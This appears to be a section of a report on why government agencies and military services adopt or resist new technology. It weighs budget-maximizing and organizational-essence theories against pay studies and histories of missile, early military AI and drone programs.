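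The executives surveyed mostly wanted to spend less than the public did. Government Executive (2002), a magazine for federal managers, reported that the survey covered 15 programs and that the executives wanted more spending than the public on only two, the environment and foreign aid. About 47 percent of the public wanted to spend more on Social Security, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives.

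Officials who are frugal in general could still favor their own agency, so Dolan also compared officials' views of their own programs with their views of others. Career officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all programs in their department. They thought public schools, which were outside the department, deserved an increase more than those programs did.

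Dolan pointed out that the public's answers may be a poor standard of comparison. Most Americans tell pollsters that the government is wasteful, but they show little thrift when asked about a particular program. The executives knew more than the public about existing government spending and what was politically possible, so they may have had much the same values but better information. Officials also have an obvious reason to sound thrifty in a survey.

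A more serious limit is that Dolan asked about Social Security spending, most of which goes to pensioners, and Dunleavy doubted that officials care much about money they pass on. Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, explain that he therefore separates an agency's core budget, which pays for its own operations, from its program budget, which covers everything it supervises, including money it passes on to others. Senior officials benefit mainly from the core budget but have to defend the whole program budget in public. An executive with no wish to raise pensions might still want more staff and a new AI unit.

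The distinction also matters for autonomous systems. Suppose an office spends $50 million a year on itself and $1 billion on drones from contractors. Doubling the order would greatly benefit the contractors but perhaps do little for the office. A service that flies the drones with its own crews and bases has more to gain from a bigger fleet, so if Dunleavy is right, it should have a stronger motive to grow than the office that signs the contracts.

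### Pay, promotion and the Pentagon

Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, found no significant positive relationship between agency growth and the salaries of individual federal white-collar employees. Niskanen's original argument relied on a link between growth and careers, which was plausible because a bigger agency has more senior posts, so its officials should get promotions and raises sooner.

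In *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994), the economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap tested whether pay rose faster in agencies whose staff had grown. They used a sample of 15,000 employees from 1980 and 1985, spread over 45 agencies, and estimated how much pay had changed in each agency for otherwise similar employees. Only one of their many tests showed a significant positive effect. Even in that test, an agency had to double in size to raise salaries by 4.4 percent compared with an agency that did not grow, or $2,640 for someone earning $60,000.

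Civil service rules explain much of this. Congress usually raised pay by the same percentage across the government, whatever had happened to a particular agency. Promotion depended heavily on seniority, so qualified people moved up even in agencies that were not growing. Agencies could also hire outsiders at most grades, so a new senior post did not always go to someone already there.

Johnson and Libecap found that the raises Congress granted federal employees from 1949 to 1990 followed inflation, and that the size of the whole federal workforce had no detectable effect on them. Federal civilian employment grew by 63 percent over the period and state and local employment by 292 percent, yet average federal pay stayed between 22 and 39 percent higher than state and local pay. Johnson and Libecap attribute this advantage to lobbying by federal unions, which won better rules and pay without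 needing larger agencies.

Johnson and Libecap also looked at voting, which might reveal a motive that people would not admit to. Employees who profit from bigger government have an extra reason to vote for it. In 1984, 77 percent of federal employees said they had voted, against 65 percent of private-sector employees. After adjusting for education, age and other differences that affect turnout, Johnson and Libecap found that federal employees were 1.6 points more likely to vote in 1984 and 1.1 points less likely in 1986, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Local government employees were 6 to 9 points more likely to vote.

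These tests cover ordinary employees, while the theory is about agency heads. A head who doubles an agency's size may get a better job elsewhere as a reward, which the agency's pay records would not show. Salary is also only one of the things Niskanen thought officials wanted. Still, most people who write budget requests and run programs are on the regular pay scale, and agency growth raised their pay very little.

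The one significant result in Johnson and Libecap's pay tests disappeared when they left out the Defense Department. This is thin evidence that the department is an exception, because a single large department that happened to gain both staff and pay during the military buildup of the early 1980s could produce the result by chance. The sample also consisted of civilians, not officers.

The armed forces may differ, however. Niskanen noted that military officers can win promotion only within their own service, which may strengthen their interest in its budget, while civil servants can move to another agency. An Air Force colonel whose career depends on a new aircraft program, for example, cannot easily transfer to the Navy. Niskanen had worked for years as a defense analyst and came to suspect that this experience had influenced his original theory. Given the pay studies, the growth explanation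 seems weakest for civilian offices buying software and more plausible for military services buying drones.

### The slack version

Niskanen added slack to his model in the 1970s and eventually dropped the assumption that officials maximize their total budgets. He cited Johnson and Libecap's pay research as one of his reasons.

In his revised account, the agency also shares its slack with the politicians who oversee it. The agency spends part on extra staff, equipment and office comforts. It spends the rest on things the overseers want, such as contracts and jobs in particular places, and in return they do not examine the agency's share too closely. A drone program could serve both sides by giving the service a new program office and a committee member's state a factory. Neither side would then have much reason to ask whether a cheaper system could do the job.

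Niskanen allowed that some officials, whom Anthony Downs had called "zealots", care mainly about their agency's output. They have a reason to cut waste, because every dollar saved can buy more of the service they believe in. In an agency buying AI, these would be the officials driven by mission need. Niskanen, who counted himself a zealot for efficiency, thought zealots usually lose.

Federal job grades provide an example of slack. Each civil service post has a grade that determines its pay, and supervisors can reclassify a post at a higher grade than the work warrants. Johnson and Libecap found that this added about 3 percent to the typical employee's salary between 1980 and 1985, on top of the raises Congress had authorized. Auditors reported the practice to Congress several times, but Congress made no real effort to stop it. Supervisors thus spent public money on their staff without their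 agencies having to grow. Their motive may have been respectable, since government pay had fallen behind private pay and they needed to keep good people.

Chile's budget office expects this kind of behavior. Cornejo Rallo (2021), in *Controlando al "burócrata maximizador del presupuesto"*, describes how the office limits both the number of people an agency may employ and the amount it may spend on them. Managers can still promote contract staff to higher grades, paying for this at first with money saved from vacant posts. When those posts are filled, the higher salaries remain and the payroll grows. In 2020 the budget office began requiring agencies to submit their planned hires and pay increases for approval. Cornejo Rallo argues that such controls presuppose a budget-maximizing official, even though economists have largely revised that theory. The controls are evidence that sponsors fear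 budget-maximizing, but officials may do less of it than sponsors fear.

Staff limits could also affect the choice between people and machines. An agency that has reached its staff limit but still has money for equipment can expand only by buying something. If it then buys AI, the staff limit may explain the purchase better than the software's merits.

If public organizations have more slack than private ones, they should have higher costs for the same work. Dollery and Hamburger describe a 1977 survey of such comparisons, which found public producers less efficient in most of the activities it covered. But many of those producers earned their income from sales, so they were not agencies in the sense used here. A later review of the same studies found that competition explained the differences better than ownership did. In a well-known comparison of two Australian airlines, the difference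 was no longer statistically significant when other researchers used more data. Slack probably exists where there is no competition, but it is hard to attribute to anything peculiar to officials.

Slack can also take the form of less effort, and officials' belief in the mission seems to affect how hard they work. When the presidency changes hands, the same US procurement officer can move into or out of political agreement with the administration. Contracts have larger cost overruns and longer delays when the officer's politics differ from the administration's, and lower morale is a likely reason. An official interested only in money or an easy life would have little reason to work differently under a new president, so the finding counts against treating officials as purely selfish.

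The slack version survives these tests partly because it is hard to test. Niskanen pointed out that real US defense spending rose by 60 percent in the 1980s without much improvement in the forces' readiness or staying power. He reasoned that if politicians can see such waste for years and do nothing, it probably serves some purpose of theirs. Officials are more likely to be responsible for the waste that nobody has found, which nobody can measure. He admitted that he did not know how to write a testable hypothesis about how much politicians and officials were each to blame.

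### Testing the motive with AI

AI systems provide a better test of officials' motives than whole budgets do, because researchers can vary individual features of a system. In a choice experiment, researchers show each official two hypothetical systems for the same task and ask which one the agency should buy, without asking directly about motives. The systems differ at random in accuracy, cost, the number of jobs they replace, and who keeps the savings.

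Suppose officials choose a system 60 percent of the time when their agency keeps the savings and 40 percent of the time when the treasury takes them. Because these features were assigned at random, the 20-point difference is the effect of keeping the money. It would not prove a growth motive, because a zealot would also want the money to provide more service. The researcher would need a third arrangement in which the agency keeps the savings but must spend them on that service. A zealot should like this nearly as much as unrestricted money, while an official who wants slack should like it much less.

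Officials may also reject a system that replaces 50 clerks either to protect the size of their office or because they doubt that the software can do the clerks' work. Researchers could separate these motives by telling some officials in the experiment that the clerks will stay on the payroll in another agency and that independent trials found no loss of quality. If those officials still object, concern for the service is a less likely reason. Dolan's comparison would help here too, because mission need alone would not easily explain why officials favored labor-saving AI in other agencies but not in their own.

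Even a careful experiment of this kind uses imaginary money. An official who picks the more accurate system on a screen does not have to face a union or explain a failed purchase to a legislative committee, and may guess what the researcher is looking for. A sponsor could test real choices by randomly selecting which of several similar agencies may keep what an AI system saves and requiring the others to return it. If the agencies that kept their savings bought more AI, auditors could then check whether they had spent the savings on the service or on their own comforts.

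## Histories of missile and early military AI programs

Nobody has yet run a trial like that on real agencies, but historians have studied officials who were spending real money. A program history can show who pushed for a system, who resisted it, and what they said in private, where they had less reason to make their motives sound noble.

The weakness of program histories is that historians choose striking cases. A fight between two services leaves letters, leaks and hearings, but few books are written about a service that quietly bought a useful machine or did without one. Program histories can therefore show how need, growth and inertia work, but not how often each prevails. Historians also know how the programs turned out. Gainor (2011), in *United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, argues that in the most influential accounts of early American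 missiles, writers worked backward from Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of October 1957, and so looked for someone to blame for a lost race.

Three of the four programs below built ballistic missiles, rockets that burn their fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coast to the target. These missiles are the closest early precedent for the drone because they did a bomber's job without a crew, but they did not choose among actions and so were not autonomous systems.

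### Thor and Jupiter

In February 1955 a panel of scientists led by James Killian warned President Eisenhower about the risk of a Soviet surprise attack and recommended an intermediate-range missile as a stopgap until the United States could build an intercontinental one. The political scientist Michael Armacost noted in *The Politics of Weapons Innovation* (1969), the standard account, that no military requirement for such a missile existed at the time. The Air Force and the Army both wanted to build it anyway.

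In *Whose Role Is It Anyway?*, Deveraux (2021) uses the minutes of White House meetings to reconstruct Eisenhower's decision in December 1955 to approve two missiles with the same 1,500-mile range. The Air Force would build Thor, and the Army and Navy would build Jupiter together. Eisenhower told his defense secretary, Charles Wilson, that he approved them "with some qualms", partly because he suspected that the services had already lost months arguing over who would be in charge.

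The Army had trouble explaining why it needed a missile with such a long range. An agreement of 1954 let it develop missiles against "tactical targets" in the "zone of Army combat operations", but nobody had defined either term. The Army's own stated requirement was for a range of up to 750 miles, and General Matthew Ridgway, its chief of staff until June 1955, would have accepted 500. That June the Army's rocket team, under the German engineer Wernher von Braun, proposed a 1,000-mile missile. A month later it proposed 1,500 miles, the range the government now wanted, although the Army had made no new study of its battlefield that called for the change.

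In April 1956 Eisenhower asked Ridgway's successor, General Maxwell Taylor, what use the Army had for a missile with a range of 1,500 miles. Taylor admitted that "the Army had no clear proposals for using it at this time", but asked the president not to make a decision "freezing the Army out". His answer is unusually plain evidence that the Army was seeking organizational growth. Taylor also argued that the Army had a mission for missiles, because he expected them to replace aircraft in supporting ground troops. The Army had complained for years that the Air Force neglected that job. If the Army could not count on the Air Force for fire support, it had good reason to want its own, but that need hardly justified a range of 1,500 miles.

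The Air Force behaved no better. In August 1956 its civilian head, Donald Quarles, asked Wilson to bar the Army from any surface-to-surface missile with a range above 200 miles. Deveraux, himself an Army major, points out that Quarles attacked the Army's need for a missile rather than trying to justify Thor. Wilson agreed to the limit in November and gave the Air Force sole responsibility for operating land-based intermediate-range missiles. The Army had to keep developing Jupiter for the Air Force to use.

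The Army's best argument for Jupiter had been that crews could move it by road, which made it harder to destroy in a surprise attack. In November 1958 the Air Force told the Army to remove the features that made the missile mobile, according to a 2020 summary of Armacost's *The Thor-Jupiter Controversy*. The Air Force lacked the troops and skills to move and guard missiles in the field, so a mobile Jupiter might have brought the Army back in. The Pentagon argued that crews would have to fire within about 15 minutes of a warning, too soon for mobility to help. That argument is reasonable, but it overlooks how mobility could help a missile survive an attack that came without warning.

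Neither the Thor nor the Jupiter missile program stopped when it became redundant. In March 1956, Eisenhower told the service chiefs he wanted to concentrate on the best missile of each kind. In 1957, Defense Secretary Wilson ordered a three-man committee to merge the two programs, Time reported, but two of its members were the generals who ran them. The merger never happened, and after Sputnik the Defense Department put both missiles into production. In his *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian*, George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who advised the White House, proposed further improvements to only one missile of this class, Thor. The Air Force deployed Thor in Britain and Jupiter in Italy and Turkey, and retired the last of them in 1963.

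Mission need explains fairly well why the United States built a missile of this range, since Soviet missiles were a real worry and intercontinental missiles were still years away, but it doesn't explain why the country built two. The duplication also left the Army less money for other work. In 1957 nearly half of the Army's research and development budget went to missiles and nuclear weapons, compared with 4.5 percent for new vehicles.

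### The intercontinental missile

The Air Force's slow adoption of the intercontinental ballistic missile is hard to explain if services simply want to grow. The service stood to gain a huge program and a permanent place at the center of nuclear strategy, but it canceled its first project in 1947, when postwar budgets fell, and gave the missile high priority only in 1954.

Edmund Beard's *Developing the ICBM* (1976) argues that the United States could have had the missile considerably earlier if Air Force officers had not been so attached to bombers. Their careers gave them a reason to favor bombers. High rank required pilot training and the command of flying units, as the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* explains, so a weapon without a pilot threatened to make their skills less valuable. In March 1953 General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers,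 wrote that progress in manned flight should stay a priority "regardless of the missile program". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay* quotes the letter as the position of his commander, General Curtis LeMay.

Gainor thinks Beard gave too little weight to the engineering problems. Early atomic bombs weighed five tons and destroyed things within about half a mile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005). A missile flying 5,000 miles with 1940s guidance might have missed by 75 miles. Bombers could carry the weight and find the target, so preferring them was sensible regardless of how pilots felt about flying.

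The hydrogen bomb let the Air Force accept a smaller, less accurate missile. After the first American test in 1952, scientists said that a 1,500-pound warhead could explode with the force of a million tons of TNT. The Air Force had been asking for a missile that could carry 8,000 pounds and land within 1,500 feet of its target, which might have required a rocket 160 feet long. With the new warhead, the missile needed to carry only 3,000 pounds and could miss by two or three miles, and the rocket shrank to 75 feet.

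A civilian official, Trevor Gardner, had set up a panel of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann to review the strategic missile programs. The panel, known as the Teapot Committee, reported in February 1954 that the missile could now be built within about six years if the Air Force relaxed its specifications and reorganized the work. The Air Force made the missile a high priority in March. In May General Thomas White, the vice chief of staff, put it at the top of the research list over LeMay's objections.

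The timing supports Gainor's account, since the decision came months after the lighter warhead. But the specifications may not have been neutral. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose work Gainor discusses, found that the accuracy requirement had been too strict before the committee loosened it, and suggested that a preference for bombers may have been the reason. An organization can block a machine while appearing prudent by requiring more of it than the job needs.

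Resistance continued after the engineering objections had weakened. *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (Spinetta, 2013) recounts that in November 1955 LeMay asked for a review that would eliminate enough missile programs to pay for more bombers. He said that missiles would become reliable only after long experience in the field, yet he ranked them last for the money that would have paid for that experience. Gainor concedes that Beard's explanation fits these years better. He adds that LeMay dropped his opposition in 1958, when the Air Force began work on Minuteman, a much better, solid-fuel missile. So even the most famous bomber general eventually responded to quality, though he held missiles to a higher standard than aircraft.

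White is the hardest figure to explain with a theory of bureaucratic growth. Spinetta reports that White recalled telling his staff many times that the missile buildup hurt the Air Force they knew but was "vital for the nation". This recollection was self-serving and came long after the argument was won, but he had acted on that view at the time, against the wishes of most of his fellow generals. He had spent much of his career as a military attaché, which probably made it easier for him to give up the bomber.

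### Organizational essence

The Air Force was reluctant to pay for missiles but fought hard to control them. It tried to have them classed as aircraft, and in 1951 it gave them aircraft designations. One long-range missile became the XB-62, for "experimental bomber". The Air Force also put most of its missile money into winged, jet-powered models. According to the historian John Lonnquest, whom Gainor cites, one reason was that a missile without wings looked like an artillery shell, which would have strengthened the Army's claim to it.

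In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and at the White House, attributed this behavior to "organizational essence", the dominant group's view of what the organization's missions and capabilities should be. Bomber pilots dominated the Air Force of the 1950s, and they saw its essence as flying combat aircraft that could deliver nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union.

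Halperin predicted from this that a service struggles hardest to gain capabilities that serve its essence and to defend them against rivals. It is often indifferent to other work, even when it brings money, and may try to get rid of it altogether. It is also wary of recruits with new skills, because they may one day want to lead the service. Halperin's officers therefore want growth that keeps their own profession dominant, whereas a budget maximizer would welcome any growth.

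The Air Force kept control of the missile but developed it slowly, which was the safest course for its pilots. If the Army had taken over the missile, the Air Force would have lost its claim to strategic bombing. An Army memo left behind after a 1951 meeting predicted this loss and described as welcome the prospect of an Air Force reduced to "another Transportation Corps". But building the missile quickly would have taken money and prestige from the bomber.

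White seems to have understood that buying missiles would not be enough. In April 1958 he ordered a separate career field for missile officers, whose insignia had no pilot's wings. When a promotion list for brigadier general included too large a share of bomber pilots, he sent it back. By 1964 the Air Force had six missile wings, which gave missile officers a path to promotion, since commanding a wing was the usual route to general. Spinetta connects this to the political scientist Stephen Rosen's argument that military innovation proceeds only as fast as the young officers who practice it can be promoted. Spinetta, a fighter pilot who had also commanded drones, chose this precedent to support his case for drone crews.

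Explaining a service's decisions by its essence can become circular, because one can always say that a machine the service rejected conflicted with its essence and that one it accepted did not. A real test requires identifying the essence beforehand from something other than the decision in question, such as who gets promoted. The bomber case meets this standard well because the rule linking high rank to flying predated the missile.

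### Polaris

The Navy began as the Army's partner in developing the Jupiter missile, which was too long for ships and used liquid fuel that was dangerous to store on board. Army engineers spent much of 1956 working on problems such as ship motion and launching from submarines, according to an Army history of the program. The Navy then left to develop Polaris, a smaller, solid-fuel missile that submarines could fire from underwater.

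The military need for Polaris was strong. A submarine hidden in the ocean could survive a surprise attack that destroyed airfields, so an enemy would gain little by striking first. But many admirals were unenthusiastic. They feared the missile would use up money meant for ships, and tended to think of it as a national program that should not come out of the Navy's budget. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, backed it despite their doubts. The Navy probably accepted the missile more easily because no single profession dominated it the way bomber pilots dominated the Air Force. Aviators, submariners and surface officers all competed for influence.

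Burke gave the work to a new Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn, outside the Navy's established bureaus. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960, about three years earlier than first planned. Visitors largely credited the office's management methods, above all the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), which became famous in business and government.

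PERT breaks a project into tasks and asks for three estimates of how long each will take: an optimistic one (a), a most likely one (m) and a pessimistic one (b). It combines them into an expected time,

t = (a + 4m + b)/6.

If engineers think a valve will probably take 6 weeks, but could take as few as 4 or as many as 14, the expected time is (4 + 4 × 6 + 14)/6, or 7 weeks. A computer then adds up the times along every chain of tasks that depend on one another. The longest chain sets the finishing date, so managers know which delays matter.

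Political scientist Harvey Sapolsky found in *The Polaris System Development* (1972) that PERT had contributed little to building the missile. Many of the technical staff ignored or resented it. But its computers and colored charts impressed officials who might otherwise have interfered, and they left the office alone. Sapolsky credited the program's success largely to this kind of political skill. Its leaders made Polaris look different from every competing weapon, brought potential critics into the program, and kept their early technical goals modest.

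The Special Projects Office deceived its overseers to gain independence, but it also delivered a working missile ahead of schedule. The case complicates the test of whether an agency measures results, because measurements matter only if someone changes a decision because of them. An outsider looking at the office's charts would have rated it highly for the wrong reason, since in Sapolsky's account the people building Polaris mostly relied on other information.

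Once Polaris worked, the Navy sought a larger nuclear role. In 1960 it proposed putting the whole nuclear deterrent at sea and said that 45 submarines would "come close" to being enough. Its leaders had come to favor a strategy of threatening Soviet cities and little else, which suited submarines well. The Air Force favored attacking Soviet weapons, which called for more missiles and better accuracy. The Defense Department never made a clear choice between the two. Each strategy had serious defenders, but the services probably would not have reached the same views if each had had the other's weapons.

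### Strategic Computing

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for long-range research, began Strategic Computing, a program to create machine intelligence. The program spent about $1 billion over ten years. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of it, *Strategic Computing* (2002), is based on DARPA's records and interviews with participants.

The program's founders disagreed about how to run it. Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, wanted to build a broad base of technology, including faster chips, computer vision, speech recognition and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress would not pay for this without military applications it could picture. Japan had just announced a large national project in advanced computing, which helped the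 case for funding. The published plan combined both ideas by using three demonstrations to spur development of the technology, each with a military service as its customer.

Giving the services their own projects made political sense because DARPA has no troops and relies on others to adopt what it invents. A service with its own project was also less likely to oppose the program. Taking part cost the services little while DARPA paid most of the bills, so their participation is weaker evidence of need than purchases from their own budgets would have been.

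The Army's demonstration was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled machine that Martin Marietta tested near Denver. DARPA planned a scout that could find its own way across 50 kilometers of open country. In its first public trial, in May 1985, the vehicle followed about a kilometer of road at roughly walking pace. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometers an hour on a road and had made short, slow trips across rough ground. Shadows and changes in the light still caused errors in its vision system. The Army had not asked for such a vehicle and had no unit waiting for one, and DARPA ended the demonstrations soon afterward.

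For the Air Force, DARPA chose the Pilot's Associate, a set of expert systems that would monitor the aircraft's condition, assess threats and suggest tactics. The plan emphasized that the system would complement the pilot by taking over lower-level chores. Halperin's theory would predict this choice, since the software made the dominant profession more effective and left it in charge. An explanation based on mission need would predict it too, because fighter pilots were overloaded with information and no computer of the time could have replaced them. Two industrial teams built versions that worked in simulators, but the system never entered service in a fighter.

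The Navy's battle management project was the least futuristic of the three demonstrations and came closest to ordinary use. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, staff officers had to keep track of which ships were ready for which missions and find a substitute when one dropped out. An expert system took over much of the searching and suggested replacements far faster than the staff could by hand. It had a defined job, users who already did that job, and an old method to compare it with, and it didn't threaten anyone's command. Of the three projects, it best fits the explanation from mission need.

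Strategic Computing wound down gradually. Cooper and Kahn both left in 1985, and expert systems proved harder to extend than their promoters had hoped. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that AI was ready for so much money and cut its funding. The remaining funds moved toward very fast computers for scientific work, and by 1993 the program had been absorbed into a government-wide effort in that field. Roland and Shiman conclude that the program advanced many of its component technologies, especially parallel computing, but never combined them into the machine intelligence it had promised.

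DARPA stopped the land vehicle when it fell short, which an agency interested only in growth might not have done. But DARPA lost little by stopping, because it kept its computing budget and had a more fashionable use for it. A military service that had already recruited crews and built bases for the vehicle would have found the decision much harder.

### Does rivalry drive innovation?

Sapolsky later argued that competition among the services was a solution to the Pentagon's problems, since services that fear losing a mission have a reason to invent. Thor and Jupiter offer some support, because two teams competed for the same mission and the historian Gates Brown, whom Deveraux cites, thinks the competition improved the missiles. Armacost conceded that duplication can be worth paying for when a technical problem is urgent and nobody knows which approach will work.

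Rivalry slowed other decisions. Jacob Neufeld, an Air Force historian, concluded that fighting among the services postponed final choices on ballistic missiles and delayed the programs. If Lonnquest is right about the winged missiles, fear of the Army even steered the Air Force toward the worse technology. Competition seems to have sped up development once a sponsor had offered money for a particular weapon, but before that it encouraged the services to argue about who would own the weapons.

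A rival can also tell a sponsor things that the agency would rather hide. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Missile Hoax*, an attack on the Army's Jupiter missile by Air Force supporters, complained that the Army was presenting routine test launches as triumphs. The Army had informants too, and one of its colonels, John Nickerson, faced a court-martial over leaks about the Air Force's missile programs, as Trefz recalls in *Book Review*. Both sides were partisan and their claims needed checking, but a legislator who heard from both knew more about each missile's faults than one who heard only from the service that owned it.

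Rivalry between the services aids restraint by exposing weak programs, but it also makes those programs harder to cancel, because the service that gives up first may lose the mission permanently. Eisenhower wanted to remove that penalty. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he told his advisers that he would assign future missiles to the commands that would use them in combat, not to any of the existing services. The services kept their missiles, however, and in August 1960 his last defense secretary, Thomas Gates, settled for a joint staff to choose the missiles' targets.

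## How the US armed services took up drones

The armed services went through a similar struggle over drones, aircraft that fly with nobody on board. Most drones are only partly autonomous, but no other case shows in as much detail how a service reacts when a machine can do some of its leading profession's work. Drones also test the growth explanation better than missiles do. They need many people to operate them and often bring extra funding, so a service that simply wanted to grow should have been eager to have them.

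### Drones over Vietnam

*Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the history of the drones the Air Force flew on more than 3,500 missions in the Vietnam War. Most were versions of the Lightning Bug, a small jet that took photographs. A transport plane released it in flight, it followed a programmed route as low as 300 feet above the ground, and a helicopter caught its parachute on the way down. Almost 30 people worked on each mission.

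The best argument for the Lightning Bug drone was that it could go where commanders would not send a pilot. In February 1966, the Air Force used one as bait for a North Vietnamese air-defense missile. The drone transmitted the missile's signals until the missile destroyed it, and engineers used the recorded signals to build jammers. In December 1972, monsoon clouds covered Hanoi during a massive bombing campaign. At the campaign's peak, drones flew 77 sorties to photograph the damage, while crewed reconnaissance jets flew 12.

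Drones made only about 3 percent of reconnaissance flights over the whole Vietnam War, and they often got lost. A drone had to pass within a mile of its target to get a useful picture, but its navigation error was typically 3 percent of the distance flown, or 6 miles after a 200-mile flight. Before the 1973 ceasefire, the drones reached fewer than half of the targets on their flight plans. General Robert Marsh, who directed the Air Force's drone purchases, was not a pilot, so he had no flying career to protect. He later called the drones "more of a novelty in Vietnam than any real capability".

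The drones were also expensive. In 1969 the low-altitude models cost $100 million to buy and $250 million to operate. Much of the money came from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), a secret agency that ran spy satellites and that Ehrhard describes as a "rich uncle" to the Air Force.

While the NRO was paying for the drones, Air Force commanders fought over who should control them. Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, operated them. Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighters, complained that it had to wait too long for photographs and wanted drones of its own. In 1975 its commander, General Robert Dixon, wrote that his forces needed "a major expansion of our drone capabilities". By then the NRO had stopped paying, and in July 1976 Strategic Air Command handed the drones over to Tactical Air Command. Three years later, all of the drone programs had ended.

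This looks like a fight for territory by commanders who lost interest once they had won. Ehrhard's explanation is more charitable: the Air Force was now preparing to fight the Soviet Union in Europe, where air defenses were much stronger and civilian air traffic got in the way, and arms control agreements virtually ruled out arming the drones. Ehrhard was working for the Air Force's chief of staff when he published this, but the funding history gives his explanation some support. The Air Force was most enthusiastic when another agency paid, and officers who have to buy a system from their own budget have more reason to ask whether it works. But officers protecting the money for fighters would have made the same choice.

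Pilots did not always resist drones. General John Ryan, a bomber pilot, was skeptical of them in the 1960s. When Curtis LeMay ordered him to go and touch one, he flew to Florida, touched it and flew straight home. But after seeing drones at work in Vietnam, he expanded the effort as chief of staff. By 1972 the Air Force was directing 14 of the 16 major American drone programs. The Army showed much less interest, even though drones might have given it a whole new activity. Its officers thought the Air Force had given them poor reconnaissance in Vietnam, but the Army did so little to address the problem that DARPA began developing battlefield drones on its behalf.

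### From Amber to Predator

DARPA also paid for the ancestor of Predator, the drone that eventually changed the Air Force. Abraham Karem, an Israeli engineer, designed a propeller aircraft named Amber that stayed in the air for nearly 40 hours in June 1988. The Navy had helped pay for it, hoping it could find distant ships for Navy missiles to attack. But Congress thought the services had too many separate drone projects, so it froze funding for them and put a joint office in charge. Nobody in the Navy fought hard for Amber, and the Pentagon canceled it. General Atomics, a larger company, bought Karem's designs and kept developing a version called the Gnat 750 for foreign customers.

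The aircraft got a second chance because of the war in Bosnia. Strickland, a former CIA officer who worked on the project, tells the story in *The Early Evolution of the Predator Drone*. When James Woolsey became CIA director in February 1993, American satellites could watch Bosnia for only a few minutes a day, and he wanted a drone that could watch for hours. The Pentagon's joint office offered him one that would take more than a year to develop and cost at least $100 million. After the meeting, a CIA engineer whom Strickland calls Jane told Woolsey that her team could do it much sooner with the Gnat. The team had one flying over Bosnia after about six months.

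Jane's idea also met resistance inside the CIA, most fiercely from her immediate manager. When one of the first two aircraft crashed in the California desert, her superiors recommended slowing down, but Woolsey refused.

Pentagon officials and the Joint Chiefs of Staff then started work on a larger version, Predator, without involving any of the services. Its operators could control it by satellite, and it found its position with GPS, which solved the Lightning Bug's worst problem. In 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry assigned the Air Force to operate it.

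DeVore's *Reluctant innovators?* (2020) argues that drones generally got into the American armed forces because the Air Force and naval aviation faced competition from the CIA, the Army and the Navy's surface-ship officers. Pilots ran both organizations, and neither ever put drones ahead of crewed aircraft by choice. Politicians could not make them do it, because politicians did not know enough to judge what the technology could achieve. DeVore adds that intelligence agencies can sometimes adopt a technology faster than the armed services because they have fewer layers of management.

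Jane's story fits this last point well, since she could walk up to the director's desk. It fits DeVore's view of politicians less well, because Woolsey, though a presidential appointee, knew a good deal about drones. He had led a study of reconnaissance for an earlier CIA director, Robert Gates. If Woolsey had known less, Jane's manager might well have stopped the project, and the CIA would then have been no quicker than the Air Force.

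Gates complained in 2008 that in 1992 the Air Force "would not co-fund with CIA a vehicle without a pilot". According to the preface to Ehrhard's study, the Air Force and the NRO were then winding down a huge, stealthy reconnaissance drone program after its costs had ballooned. That may have made another joint drone project hard to sell, so the refusal may not have been pure prejudice.

### Arming and expansion

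Predator carried only cameras and other sensors at first. The journalist Richard Whittle traced how it came to carry missiles between the spring of 1999 and October 2001. The CIA was interested in the project and the White House pushed for it, but it also had a champion inside the Air Force in Big Safari, a small office that modifies aircraft quickly and had earlier managed the Lightning Bug contracts.

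Leon Panetta, who later ran both the CIA and the Defense Department, told the Hoover Institution that many of the September 11 plotters had disappeared into Pakistan's tribal areas. Pakistan objected when the United States tried to send fighter planes or troops after them, so President George W. Bush decided to try using drones as weapons. Drones could do a job that crewed aircraft could not, so the mission need was as clear as it had been over Hanoi in 1972.

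The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also created an enormous demand for surveillance. To meet it, the Air Force developed a system in which pilots in the United States flew Predators overseas by satellite, so commanders could quickly shift crews from one war to the other. Springer (2009), in *Army and Air Force Unmanned Air Reconnaissance*, reports that supply still fell short. In late 2007 the commanders of American forces around the world ranked reconnaissance and surveillance as their top need for unmanned systems.

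In the budgets for fiscal 2000 through 2006, Congress routinely gave the Air Force more money for Predators than the service had requested, according to Caitlin Lee, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation. This is hard to reconcile with the budget-maximizing model, since the Air Force was asking for less than it could get. It may have deliberately requested too few Predators, expecting Congress to add more, so that it could use its own request for fighters. But that would mean it cared about which aircraft the money bought and not just about the total, as Halperin's idea of organizational essence would predict.

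Lee attributes the Air Force's halting progress on drones to a conflict within its culture. The service was proud of both its pilots and its technology, and by 1970 its fighter commanders had become highly sensitive to casualties. Drones fit the pride in technology and the concern about casualties, but conflicted with the pride in pilots. Lee treats culture as a cause whose effects researchers can test against evidence, which is harder than using it to describe a decision afterward.

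Until the Air Force began choosing additional drone bases in 2016, drone pilots had only one wing they could hope to command, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Missile officers had gained six wings within a decade of the Air Force's commitment to their weapon. Twenty years after the Air Force took over the Predator, its drone pilots still had far fewer chances to become generals.

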